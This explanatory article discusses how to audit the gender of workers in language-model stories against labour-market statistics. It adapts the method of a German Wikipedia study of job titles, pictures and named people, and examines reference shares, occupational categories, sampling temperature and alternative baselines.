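# Auditing the gender of workers in language model outputs against labour-market statistics, with a method from Wikipedia research

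## Background on workforce figures, Wikipedia and language models

An audit of occupational gender compares the women and men who appear in texts about a job with the women and men who do the job. Researchers have audited search engines, encyclopedias and, more recently, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *(Weitergeleitet von Journalistin)*, for example, Zagovora, Flöck and Wagner (2017) found that the German Wikipedia article "Journalist" named 41 men and 18 women, so about 31 percent of the people named were women. Many of its pictures showed men and two showed women. Readers who typed "Journalistin", the female form of the job title, were redirected to "Journalist", the male form. The study takes its title from the small notice they saw there, which means "redirected from Journalistin". German speakers also use the male form for people of mixed or unknown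 gender, a practice called the generic masculine, so readers cannot tell from the article's title alone whom it is about.

Someone can ask a language model for a story about a journalist without specifying the journalist's gender. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) uses a prompt of this kind. It gives a person's job, mentions whether the person went to university, and asks for a narrative of at most 300 words in which the model fills in missing details such as name and gender. Journalist was not among the paper's 15 occupations, but the prompt works with any job title. Each story usually centres on one woman or one man, so the share of women calculated from a single story is either zero or 100 percent, and a second request may produce a journalist of the other gender. A share that can usefully be compared with other figures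 requires many stories, and those stories depend on the wording of the prompt, the model and its settings.

Zagovora and colleagues studied how Wikipedia presents the gender of workers because they suspect that such presentations influence which careers young people consider. They cite an image-search experiment by Kay and colleagues, in which altering the gender ratio in the results slightly shifted people's estimates of the proportions of men and women in a field.

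### Counting the women in an occupation

To work out the share of women in a job, a statistical office needs to know workers' sex and occupation and must sort thousands of job titles into groups. Some offices take the data on workers from administrative records, while others survey a sample of households.

Germany's main workforce figures by occupation come from the reports that employers must file with the social insurance system for every employee. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Statistik der sozialversicherungspflichtigen und geringfügigen Beschäftigung* (2025), the federal employment agency's quality report on its own count, describes the procedure. The reports usually go to a health insurer, which checks them and corrects them if necessary, then to the pension insurers' data centre, and then to the agency. The agency combines the reports for each insurance number into one employment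 history and counts the people who had a job on the last day of the month. It waits about six months before finalising the count because reports arrive late. It counts a person with several regular jobs once, under the most recent report.

These records are more reliable on sex than on occupation. The agency rates the entry for sex as very good, because it matters for insurance. The job code serves mainly statistical purposes. Employers have some leeway in choosing the code and the agency cannot check it person by person, so the agency puts brackets around any occupational count below 100 as a warning. The count leaves out civil servants and the self-employed, and covers about 80 percent of people in work. The omission is sizeable for journalists, since 54,000 of the 204,000 people in editing and journalism are self-employed, according to Destatis, the federal statistical office.

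In the United States, the workforce figures come from interviews for the *Current Population Survey*, which samples about 60,000 households, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook. Interviewers try to reach one responsible person in each household and ask what work every member aged 15 or over did during one particular week, generally the week that includes the 12th of the month. The Census Bureau, which conducts the interviews, says a household stays in the survey for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four. The Bureau of Labor Statistics averages the monthly figures for each year. It notes that its 2025 averages cover eleven months because a government shutdown prevented the October interviews.

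According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, the United States had about 86,000 news analysts, reporters and journalists in 2025, and 41.1 percent of them were women. An auditor can use this percentage as a reference share, which is the share of women in an occupation according to whichever figure the auditor has picked for comparison. Because the figures come from a sample survey, the table gives no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, so an auditor who relies on it has no reference share for actors (43,000) or economists (34,000).

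The share of women in an occupation also depends on how jobs are grouped. According to BIBB, the German institute for vocational training, the official German classification groups occupations with similar tasks, knowledge and skills, and one of its groups is "editing and journalism". The American table lists editors and journalists separately, and 63.2 percent of its 113,000 editors are women. Merging the two American categories would raise the share of women from 41 percent for journalists alone to about 54 percent. A reference share is therefore reliable for its own category, but that category may not match what a reader understands by "journalist".

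### The making of a Wikipedia article

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and with few exceptions anyone can edit an article. Most editors are men. Zagovora and colleagues cite an estimate that women make up 16.1 percent of editors. Wikipedia's rules ask editors to support what they write with published sources, which appear as footnotes. Each article has a public edit history, which contains every saved version, the time it was saved and the account that made the change. Each article also has a talk page where editors discuss their disagreements.

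A patient researcher can find out who added the eighteenth woman to "Journalist", when they did so, and which source they relied on. Editors' reasons are sometimes recorded too. Zagovora and colleagues found talk-page discussions in which editors had agreed to put all professions under their generic masculine name to keep navigation simple. That agreement explains many of the redirects from female to male titles better than a guess about the editors' opinions of women would.

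Articles are also useful because everyone who opens one at a given moment, such as "Journalist" in the German edition, sees the same words and pictures. The articles in the German category for occupations drew about 30.7 million views in 2016. Articles do change, sometimes daily, but the old versions stay available, so someone who doubts the count of 41 men and 18 women can open the version in question and count again.

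### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a text and gives a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. A higher score means that the token fits better as a continuation of the text. A program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. A 300-word story takes several hundred draws.

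Each token the program draws depends on all the earlier ones, so a character's gender tends to be settled early. Once the program has drawn "Maria" or "he", tokens that agree with that gender become far more probable, and the rest of the story mostly keeps to it.

Temperature is a setting that controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. When the program converts scores into probabilities, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A T below 1 stretches the differences between scores, and a T above 1 shrinks them.

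An auditor can find very different shares of women and men at different temperatures, even when the model and its scores stay the same. Suppose that after "The journalist picked up the phone." the next token can only be "She", with a score of 2.0, or "He", with a score of 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the odds of "She" against "He" are exp(0.4), or about 1.5 to 1, so "She" comes up in 60 percent of draws. At a temperature of 0.2, the odds are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, and "She" comes up in 88 percent. Near zero, "She" comes up almost every time. For this reason, Gadhia and colleagues ran every prompt at four temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0, and collected 20 stories for each open prompt at each temperature from every version of the model they tested.

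The scores come from training, which has two phases. In pretraining, a computer has the model predict each next token in passages from a very large body of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. If sentences about journalists in that text continue with "he" more often than "she", the weights come to reflect that. The resulting model, called a base model, is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Gadhia and colleagues therefore gave it a description that broke off at the first words of the story, for it to continue, while they gave later versions of their model a plain instruction to write a narrative.

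Post-training turns the base model into something that answers requests. The model in their study was OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published both the training data and the intermediate versions, something that commercial developers rarely do. Its post-training has three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token exercise on about 2.1 million examples of an instruction with a suitable response.
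- Direct preference optimization works with pairs of responses to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sets tasks whose answers a program can check, and strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

All three steps change the weights that determine whether "she" or "he" follows a mention of a journalist. A step can therefore shift the gender of characters in stories even if it was not designed to. In OLMo 3, the odds of a female character rose with each step.

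A trained language model has no equivalent of Wikipedia's edit history. Its weights blend the influence of an enormous number of passages and training examples, without recording which ones mattered for a given sentence. If a model's story about a journalist is about a woman named Maria, readers cannot trace that detail to an editor or a cited source.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers use the word "bias" for different things, the simplest being a departure from a reference figure. For a language model, the model share is the share of outputs about an occupation in which the worker is a woman, for a stated set of prompts and settings. Subtracting the reference share gives the gap, in percentage points. If 60 out of 100 stories about a journalist had a woman as the journalist, the model share would be 60 percent. The gap against the American figure of 41.1 percent would be +18.9 points,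 meaning that the share of women is higher in the stories than in the workforce. Gadhia and colleagues measure this kind of departure when they leave gender out of the prompt and compare the results with the American statistics. They say they use those statistics as a point of reference and do not think models ought to match them.

"Bias" can also mean unequal treatment of individuals. Tests for this vary the stated gender and hold everything else constant. Gadhia and colleagues also used pairs of prompts describing a man and a woman in the same job with the same education, and compared, among other things, how favourably the stories portrayed them. The base model portrayed the women slightly more favourably. Outside fiction, the standard worry is that a model screening job applications will rank a woman's below an identical one from a man, which can be detected without employment statistics.

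Finally, bias in everyday speech is a prejudice held by whoever wrote the text. Zagovora and colleagues use the word throughout but take care not to imply any deliberate attempt to discriminate. The talk-page agreement about male titles supports this to some extent, since a wish for simple navigation was enough to produce the redirects. With a language model, it is hard even to say whose prejudice it would be, because the people who wrote the pretraining text and those who chose the post-training examples had attitudes but did not write the story.

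A gap between a model's output and workforce figures can occur without unequal treatment, and unequal treatment can occur without a gap. A model might make exactly 41 percent of its journalists women, leaving almost no gap, and still treat them unequally by describing them as less competent. Another might produce a large gap while portraying women and men equally well. An audit against workforce figures measures only the gap, so a finding of unequal treatment or prejudice needs other evidence.

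### From a stored article to generated text

Zagovora and colleagues compared the job titles, pictures and personal names in Wikipedia articles with German employment figures. The same figures are available to anyone auditing a language model, but there is no article to compare them with. This means there is no title that every reader sees, no redirect from "Journalistin", no fixed list of 59 people and no record of who added them. The question is which steps of the Wikipedia method still work when the text is generated anew for each request, and what could replace the others.

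## How the Wikipedia audit worked and what it found

Zagovora and colleagues examined German Wikipedia articles about jobs, recording whether the title is the male or the female form, the gender of the people shown in the pictures, and the gender of those named in the text. They then checked how far the share of women in the workforce could account for the results. Zagovora's (2016) master's thesis, *Measuring Gender Inequalities of German Professions on Wikipedia*, had already set out most of the procedure, along with several tests that the joint paper omits.

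### From a list of job titles to 885 articles

The audit started from the Federal Employment Agency's list of occupations. An entry usually gives both forms of a title in one string, such as "Lehrer/in" for a teacher. Rules split each string into a male title ("Lehrer") and a female one ("Lehrerin"), with special rules for irregular pairs such as "Krankenpfleger" and "Krankenschwester" for a nurse. This produced 4,274 pairs. Another 183 titles, such as "PR-Fachkraft", do not indicate a gender.

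To find the matching articles, the researchers collected everything in Wikipedia's categories for professions, public positions and people by occupation, down to the fifth level of subcategories. Because spellings vary, they also accepted near matches, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one word into the other. A pair of words became a candidate if the distance was at most 2, or if 1 minus the distance divided by the length of the longer word was at least 0.8. "Richter" (judge) and the unrelated word "Gichter" differ in one letter out of seven, so they score 0.86 and pass. The researchers therefore also checked every match by hand, and ended up with 885 articles.

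That is about a fifth of the titles on the list. Zagovora attributes this to very specialised entries, such as one for a company's environmental protection officer, and tried a second list of about 27,000 titles. It led to just over 1,100 articles, of which 25 had female titles, so a longer list would hardly have changed the findings.

The workforce figures came from the agency's employment count for 30 June 2015. Each job title has a code that places it in an occupational group, and the audit gave the title that group's share of women. This produced a figure for 871 of the 885 professions, but not for very general titles such as "Leiter" (head). On average, women made up 37.9 percent of the workforce in the professions with an article.

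### Titles and redirects

The authors classified each profession by what readers would find if they typed in its male or female title:

- **Male:** only the male title has an article, or the female title redirects to the male one.
- **Female:** only the female title has an article, or the male title redirects to the female one.
- **Neutral:** both titles have their own articles, the only article has a neutral title, or a gendered title redirects to a neutral title or to the name of a field.

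They left out professions with no page at all and redirects to articles outside their list of jobs.

The result was 812 male cases, 6 female and 55 neutral. The neutral cases are 8 professions with two articles, 36 with a neutral title, and 11 in which one gendered title has an article and the other redirects elsewhere, such as to a field of work. Redirects were also lopsided, with 214 leading from a female title to the male one and 5 going the other way. In most of the 812 male cases, the female title had no page at all, not even a redirect.

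To test whether the titles follow the workforce, the researchers compared the three groups using rank-sum tests. Such a test sorts the jobs from two groups by their share of women and calculates how likely it is that chance alone would put one group so much higher in the order. Because they made three comparisons, the researchers required a p-value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, in each. The six professions with female titles had significantly higher shares of women than either of the other groups, ranging from 82 to 100 percent with a median of 93.7. The male and neutral groups did not differ significantly, and the median share of women was slightly higher under male titles (35.5 percent) than under neutral ones (28.3 percent).

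The authors then fitted a logistic regression, a model that turns a number into a probability. With w as the percentage of women in a job, the probability that the job has a female-only title is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−35.53 + 0.364w))).

Each additional percentage point of women multiplies the odds of a female title by exp(0.364), or 1.44. But the odds start so low that a female title is still very unlikely at 80 percent women, where the sum −35.53 + 0.364w is about −6.4 and the reported probability is 0.001. At 99 percent, the sum is about 0.5 and the probability is 0.63. The two outcomes become equally likely between 97 and 98 percent women.

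This threshold is uncertain because it rests on only six professions with a female title. The 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0.10 to 0.63, so each additional percentage point of women could multiply the odds of a female title by anything from 1.1 to 1.9. The model's reported accuracy of 99 percent is little evidence for the threshold, since always guessing "no female title" would be right for 853 of the 859 professions in the analysis. For at least half of the six, a female title is unlikely under the model, given their share of women.

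The more robust finding is that male titles occur in occupations at every level from 0 to 100 percent women, including nursing (about 85 percent) and secretarial work (about 88 percent), while female titles occur only in occupations where nearly everyone is a woman.

### Pictures

The researchers downloaded the images in the articles, leaving out icons, diagrams and anything no wider than 100 pixels. This left 906 images from 345 articles. At least three workers on CrowdFlower, a site for small paid tasks, looked at each image. When a picture showed several people, the workers recorded the gender of the dominant person, or of the majority if no one dominated. The researchers had labelled 15 percent of the images themselves and mixed these in with the rest, and they excluded any worker whose accuracy on them fell below 70 percent.

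Agreement among the workers, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75, which is usually considered substantial. Fleiss' kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

Men appeared in 44.8 percent of the images and women in 12.4 percent. Another 34.3 percent showed nobody, and the rest showed equal numbers of men and women or people whose gender the workers could not determine. The table breaks down the results by the workforce, and its last column excludes images without a clear gender.

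| Jobs | Images of men | Images of women | Women as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44.8% | 12.4% | 22% |
| More than 50% women | 38.4% | 20.4% | 35% |
| More than 50% men | 47.4% | 8.4% | 15% |
| At least 70% women | 33.0% | 32.1% | 49% |
| At least 70% men | 48.7% | 6.7% | 12% |

Women are clearly underrepresented in the pictures of jobs that mostly women do. Where they hold at least 70 percent of the jobs, they appear in only about half of the pictures with a clear gender, a gap of at least 20 points. The jobs that mostly men do are harder to judge, because the paper does not give women's average share of the jobs in the bottom row. If that share were 12 percent, the pictures would match the workforce exactly.

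A general shift towards men describes the error in Wikipedia's pictures better than exaggeration does. Exaggeration would make jobs dominated by either gender look even more dominated by it, but the pictures make female-dominated jobs look less female than they are.

The audit also tested whether articles on jobs with more women at least show more women. It ranked the jobs by the share of women in the workforce, ranked them again by the share of images showing women, and correlated the two sets of ranks. The resulting Spearman's rank correlation was 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

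The correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, regardless of the size of the gap. It would be a perfect 1 if every article showed exactly 20 points fewer women than the workforce has. The actual value of 0.34 is low, because the workforce ranking accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in the image ranking. The correlation is probably weak partly because there were so few images per article. The 345 articles had an average of 2.6 images each, and a third of the images showed no people, so one more photograph can move an article a long way up or down the ranking.

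### People mentioned by name

The audit used two methods to find names. The first followed links from each job article to biographies that Wikipedia classifies under "Frau" (woman) or "Mann" (man). The second used software to pick out personal names in the text, then looked up the first names in gender dictionaries. For people covered by both methods, the assigned genders differed in 2.77 percent of cases. Together, the methods found 5,085 people in 411 articles, 4,272 men and 813 women.

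On average, 83 percent of the people named in an article were men, and in half of the articles the share was at least 98 percent. The article "Konstrukteur" (design engineer) named 30 men and no women. Exceptions included "Model", with 78 women and 39 men. Even for jobs with a female majority, men made up 88 percent of the names in the median article. The rank correlation between the gender shares among the names and in the workforce was 0.27, a little lower than for the pictures.

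An article about a job may name people who have never done it, such as a politician in an article on journalists. Zagovora included these people, reasoning that everyone mentioned contributes to the reader's image of the profession. That is sensible for studying what readers come across, but it makes the comparison with a count of employees less exact. Excluding them all would still leave a mismatch, because encyclopedias name people for being notable. One could equally well compare the people named with winners of professional awards, for example.

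The thesis also reports that 57 percent of the women named had no link to a biography of their own, compared with 37 percent of the men, which the joint paper leaves out. An audit that relied on links alone would have found that women were 11 percent of the people named, rather than the combined figure of 16 percent.

### The workforce and the even split

In the paper, 92.5 percent of the articles with names were "male-biased", 3.1 percent were "female-biased" and 4.4 percent were equal. The authors called an article male-biased if more than half of the people it named were men, regardless of the share of men in the workforce. In practice, according to a footnote in the thesis, they counted an article as equal if the split was within five points of even. Articles with fewer than ten names had to have exactly equal numbers of men and women.

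The direction of an article's measured bias can depend on whether it is compared with an even split or with the workforce. Suppose women hold 10 percent of the jobs in a trade and make up 20 percent of the people named in its article. The article is biased toward men compared with an even split, but toward women compared with the workforce. If women hold 90 percent of the jobs in another occupation and its article names equal numbers of women and men, the article matches an even split, but the share of women in it is 40 percentage points lower than in the workforce.

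In the study's data, women hold less than 36 percent of the jobs in about half of the professions. Even if every article had mirrored the workforce, about half of them or more would therefore have counted as male-biased. The actual share was much higher, at 92.5 percent, so the articles do overrepresent men, but only part of that figure is a departure from the workforce. Comparing averages shows the gap more directly, since women were 17 percent of the people named and 37.9 percent of the workers, a difference of about 21 points.

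*Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (Singh, Chayko and colleagues, 2019) compared the gender of people in online pictures of jobs with American labour statistics. The researchers used Bing to collect up to 100 portrait photographs per job from each of several websites, including Wikipedia, and used software to label the gender of the people shown. Among the Wikipedia pictures for "librarian", 24.5 percent showed women, while 79.0 percent of American librarians were women. For nurses the figures were 71.0 and 89.3 percent, for computer programmers 9.5 and 21.2, and for civil engineers 2.5 and 14.6. On average, women's share of the Wikipedia pictures was 24.1 percentage points below their share of workers, the largest gap among the four sites compared.

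They then scored the same pictures again, counting a departure from the workforce share as positive if it went towards an even split. Wikipedia's average became +12.2, mainly because librarians scored +54.5. The rule is too generous here because it gives full credit for overshooting an even split. A share of 24.5 percent is almost as far from half as 79.0 percent is. The rule can therefore reward a website for leaving women out of a profession in which they are the majority.

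### What could explain the rest

Zagovora and colleagues offer several explanations for the excess of men that the workforce does not account for. They tested some of them.

One possible explanation is that Wikipedia reflects usage on the rest of the web. The researchers counted Google hits for both forms of each title and calculated (male hits − female hits) / (male hits + female hits), which runs from −1 (only the female title occurs) to +1 (only the male title occurs). "Hebamme", the usual word for a midwife, had almost a million hits and the male "Entbindungspfleger" about 100,000, which gives roughly −0.8. Most professions had more hits for the male title. Half of the six professions with female-only titles had at least 13 times as many hits for the female form as for the male.

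The paper contradicts itself here. According to the text, a one-unit rise in this measure multiplies the odds of a male-only title by 11.48, but the caption of the coefficient table applies the same factor to female-only titles. The text is almost certainly right. The model's intercept is 2.41, so for a profession with equal hits it predicts the outcome with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2.41)), or about 92 percent. That is close to the 93 percent of professions that have male-only titles and incompatible with the six that have female-only ones. The caption seems to have swapped the labels of two models.

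Once the labels are corrected, titles do follow the web hits. It is less clear that this is a separate explanation, because the generic masculine may influence both Wikipedia titles and web hits. For example, a page that uses "Lehrer" for a mixed group of teachers adds to the male count.

The generic masculine explains the titles well. If editors use the male form for everyone, the share of women in a job should not affect its title until the male form sounds odd, and the data roughly fit this pattern. The talk-page agreements to use the generic masculine also support this explanation. The paper notes that the effect on a reader is the same whatever the motive, and suggests moving every article to a gender-neutral title, with redirects from both gendered forms.

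That would address only the titles. The grammar of a title doesn't determine whose photograph an editor picks. Articles that already had neutral titles showed six times as many images of men as of women, compared with four times as many in articles with male titles.

The authors attribute the imbalance in pictures and names to history. Old trades such as smithing have centuries of records, mostly about men, and people often become famous only after their death. Zagovora tested this by counting only people born after 1960. Measured against an even split, the proportion of male-biased articles fell from 92.5 to 71.6 percent and the proportion of female-biased ones rose from 3.1 to 21.9 percent, so history explains a good deal of the imbalance.

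Long-dead men in the data do not seem to fully explain the weak match with the modern workforce. If they did, the rank correlation should have been higher for people born after 1960, but it was 0.23 for that group and 0.27 for everyone. The test is limited because birth dates were available only for people with their own Wikipedia article, and women were already scarcer among them.

Finally, most editors are men. The authors consider this a likely influence but not the only one, since editors also depend on sources that may be unbalanced. The authors did not test this, though Wikipedia's edit histories would make a test possible in principle.

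### Later studies of Wikipedia

Wikipedia article titles often treat men as the default even in English, which lacks German's generic masculine. Falenska and Çetinoğlu (2021), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Wikipedia*, examined article titles on all subjects in English, German, Polish and Turkish. They searched for titles with words such as "women" or "male", removed those words, and looked for articles with the same remaining title. English Wikipedia had 4,438 cases of an article about women alongside a general one, with no counterpart for men, and 155 cases of the reverse. For example, it had an article titled "Finland women's national football team" and another titled "Finland national football team", which was about the men.

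The other three languages were similarly lopsided, including Turkish, which has no grammatical gender (161 cases against 4). Most of the cases concerned sport, but the pattern also appeared in occupations. For example, there was a "List of Albanian women writers" and a "List of Albanian writers", but no list of men. Men are the default both here, where women get a separate page as a special case, and in the German job articles, where the male title obscures women. Some of the imbalance comes from sports bodies rather than editors, because some of these bodies give only their women's competitions a gendered name.

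In *Visual Gender Biases in Wikipedia*, Beytía, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) studied biographies in ten languages and separated the decision to give someone an article from what editors later put in it. Most of the imbalance came from the first step. Women's share of biographies ranged from 14.7 percent in Russian to 22.5 percent in Hindi. Women's articles were on average at least as good as men's, and in most of the languages they were longer, but men had slightly more pictures in six languages, including English. Editors looking for a well-known practitioner to mention or link to in an article about a job will therefore find far more biographies of men.

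In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared gender bias in images and text. They examined more than a million images for thousands of social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", mainly from Google, with a replication on English Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia images, 68 percent of the faces were male. They also concluded that the bias is weaker in Wikipedia's text. But Bri and Bayer (2024), in *Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"*, a review in Wikipedia's own newsletter, noted that the language data behind this comparison came from a collection of 5.6 billion words and symbols, of which about 4.3 billion were newswire. This does not affect the finding about images, but the one about text may reflect news agencies' writing more than Wikipedia's.

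Guilbeault and colleagues also compared the Google images for 685 occupations with American workforce figures. On their scale, where −1 is entirely female and +1 entirely male, the workforce averaged 0.08 and the images 0.15. These averages correspond to about 46 percent women in the workforce and 42.5 percent in the images, a gap of −3.5 points. This gap is far smaller than those for German Wikipedia, but the two studies differ in country, occupations and source of images, so the difference cannot be attributed to Wikipedia alone.

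Counting women can also miss a distortion in how they appear. Guilbeault and colleagues (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women looked younger than men across occupations in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Wikipedia and four other platforms. The American census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce.

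## What the official figures count and what else could serve as a reference

Zagovora and colleagues studied German articles for German readers, so the German employment count was a natural source of reference shares. A language model has users in many countries, so its auditor has to choose a source. To define a reference share exactly, the auditor must state which people it covers, in which country, on what date and under which occupational category.

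### Who counts as a worker

The German agency's count of employees leaves out freelance journalists, schoolteachers with civil-servant status and people who work unpaid in a family shop. Many German schoolteachers are civil servants, so the reference share for teaching describes only the rest. The American Current Population Survey collects its data from households and counts all of these groups as employed. Unpaid family workers make little difference to its figures, though, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics put their number at only 38,000 in 2025, out of 163.5 million people in work.

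India's Periodic Labour Force Survey also collects its data from households, so it can reach people who have no contract or registered employer. This matters because much of India's work is informal. But interviewers can record only the work that a household reports. If a relative describes a woman as a housewife, the survey may miss her hours on the family's plot or at a market stall.

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, found a pattern that would fit such an undercount. To get local opinions to compare language models with, the team, nearly all at the World Bank, surveyed 695 adults recruited through Facebook advertisements: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Respondents said who most often does each of 12 occupations and 10 household roles in their country. They answered on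 a scale from almost always men (−2) to almost always women (+2), and the average was the role's score.

Across occupations, the correlation between these scores and the official percentages of women was 0.95 in the United States and 0.42 in India. With only 12 occupations, the Indian figure could easily be due to chance. When the researchers split the Indian occupations by sector, the correlation was 0.89 for six formal jobs (doctor, primary school teacher, university teacher, legislator, secretary and engineer) and −0.01 for informal ones. They attribute the mismatch to official surveys undercounting women in informal work, which earlier research had described, but they did not test this explanation.

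These correlations are based on small samples. Random noise in the answers of the 30 American respondents would normally weaken a correlation, so it is unlikely to have produced the 0.95, but 30 Facebook users may not represent the country. The result for India's formal jobs is much less certain because it covers only six jobs. A standard 95 percent confidence interval around its correlation of 0.89 runs from about 0.28 to 0.99.

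The respondents may also have been wrong about informal work. They were younger, more urban and more educated than other people in their countries, and may know more about who works as a doctor or a secretary than about who grows food for the market. Some job titles were also ambiguous. For example, a "cook" can work in a restaurant or at home. Either problem could produce the same pattern even if there were no undercount.

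If the undercount is real, it makes a model's share of women look too high in an audit. Suppose women do 35 percent of the work in an informal trade but the official figure is 20 percent. A model whose stories had 35 percent women in that trade would match reality and still show a gap of +15 points. For India, official shares are therefore a safer reference for formal jobs than for informal ones.

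### The date of the figure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that women were 32 percent of American physicians and surgeons in 2005 (*Women in the professions*, 2006) and 34 percent in 2011 (*Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011*, 2012). *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024), a study of how texts mention workers' gender, lists a labour-market figure of 43.8 percent for physicians. If 40 percent of the doctors in a model's stories were women, that share would be 8 points above the 2005 figure but about 4 points below the most recent one. Some of the apparent rise may come from a change of category, because the older figures also include surgeons.

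An audit of stories set in the present should use the latest figure, even though much of the text a model learned from is older. Older figures may still help explain a gap.

### Matching job titles to categories

People write prompts with everyday words such as "scientist", but statistical offices publish figures for occupational categories. Gadhia and colleagues matched three of their 15 job titles to very broad American occupational groups. The table gives the share of women in each group in 2025, calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts of women and men.

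| Word in the prompt | American group | Women | Others in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Life, physical, and social science occupations | 49.4% | Psychologists, chemical technicians |
| Engineer | Architecture and engineering occupations | 19.3% | Architects, surveyors |
| Teacher | Education, training, and library occupations | 74.4% | Professors, librarians |

The figure for "scientist" combines fields with very different shares of women. *Comment on "Politicizing science funding undermines public trust in science"* (2025) includes American figures for 2021 for workers with at least a bachelor's degree. Women were 61 percent of social scientists, 46 percent of life scientists and 33 percent of physical scientists. If 45 percent of the scientists in a model's stories were women, and nearly all the stories took place in physics laboratories, the model's share would be about 4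 points below the figure for the broad group and 12 points above the figure for physical scientists. The choice of category therefore decides whether the model shows too few women or too many.

Audits also use different figures for the same word. For "assistant", *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) used 78.6 percent women, while *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* used 87.5 percent, both from American labour statistics. *Whose wife is it anyway?* (2024), a study of machine translation, arrived at 43.84 percent women for "scientist". Its list of matching categories includes both the broad science group and many of that group's members, such as chemists and economists, who may therefore be counted twice.

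"Assistant" is hard to match to a single occupational category because it covers so many jobs. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) matched it to 15 categories, from dental assistants to legal secretaries, and averaged their shares of women, weighted by number of workers. This weighting is right if the prompt could mean any of these jobs. But a model may write mostly about office assistants, in which case the average includes many workers who never appear in its stories.

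Some words for workers have no category in the official figures. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026) used the figure for aerospace engineers (16.5 percent women) for astronauts, and the figure for musicians and singers (37.5 percent) for drummers. Gadhia and colleagues matched "entrepreneur" to "Managers, all other", a leftover category. An entrepreneur could start a bakery or a software company, so no category based on the content of the work can fit.

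European classifications also group different occupations together. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) used German occupational groups, which put engineers and machine operators in the same group and so give them the same share of women. A table of Dutch jobs in *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) lists exactly 79.6 percent women for both psychologists and sociologists, which suggests that they share a category. If so, a model's errors in the gender balance of the two professions could cancel out and go undetected.

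An auditor can avoid most of these problems by testing only job titles that closely match one category, though this leaves a much shorter list. Either way, the auditor should publish the full mapping from titles to categories with the results.

### When the male and female titles get different codes

A person or a program has to assign each job description an occupation code before anyone can calculate the share of women or men in an occupation. The official German classification has 1,286 detailed categories, and researchers are testing whether language technology can help with the coding. In German, the code assigned can depend on whether the worker used the male or female form of the job title.

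Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took job titles from a 2019 telephone survey of 1,415 adults in Germany and found 39 that appeared in both masculine and feminine forms, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" for an author. They used five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each job title, the system suggested the five categories whose official texts had the most similar lists.

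The male and female forms of a job title received different suggestions in 54 to 82 percent of the pairs, depending on the model and on which parts of the official texts the researchers used. A pair counted as different if even one of the five suggested codes differed, which makes this a strict test. "Autor" and "Autorin" shared their first suggestion but differed in three of the five. The suggestions for "Autor" included composers and publishing managers, while those for "Autorin" included editors and notaries.

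Different suggestions do less harm if the correct code is still among them. Kononykhina and colleagues checked how often it was, using codes assigned by professional coders as the reference. OpenAI's model included the correct code in about 62 percent of cases, and the other four models did so in about half. In one setup, OpenAI's model included it 18 percentage points more often for female titles than for male ones, but with 39 pairs that is a difference of only seven titles.

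The experiment matters for auditors who use embeddings to match hundreds of job titles to official categories. If they enter only the male forms, some jobs may get a different reference share than they would with the female forms. Auditors can enter both forms and check by hand wherever the results differ. The experiment does not show that German employment figures are wrong, since the agency gets its codes from employers.

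### Even splits and public opinion

An auditor can use a reference other than the workforce. Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, compared five OpenAI models with three references: American labour statistics, people's ratings of how male or female a job is, and an even split between men and women. Bas gave each model a sentence about a worker and used the probabilities of the answers "male" and "female".

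The measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If a model gives probability p to "female" and the reference share is q, the divergence for that job is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 0.90 for a nurse, and 88 percent of nurses are women. The model's answer almost matches the workforce, with a divergence of about 0.002, but is far from an even split, with a divergence of about 0.37.

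All five models were closer to the labour statistics than to an even split or to people's ratings. GPT-4o's average divergence from an even split was 90 percent higher than its average divergence from the statistics, and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 320 percent higher. The comparison with people's ratings is less secure because it covered 404 entries, while the comparison with labour statistics covered 316, so part of the difference may come from the choice of jobs. In contrast, Kotek and colleagues (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, used a different task and found that models followed people's beliefs about jobs more closely than the labour statistics.

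An even split between men and women needs no data, and *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as a fair reference alongside the American workforce. But an even split works badly when a prompt specifies a time or place. Suppose the prompt is for a story about a famous surgeon in London in 1850. To match an even split, a model would have to make the surgeon a woman in half of its stories, although almost no women could practise surgery then. The current workforce would be a poor reference too. For such a prompt, the auditor should use workforce data from that time and place or leave the prompt out.

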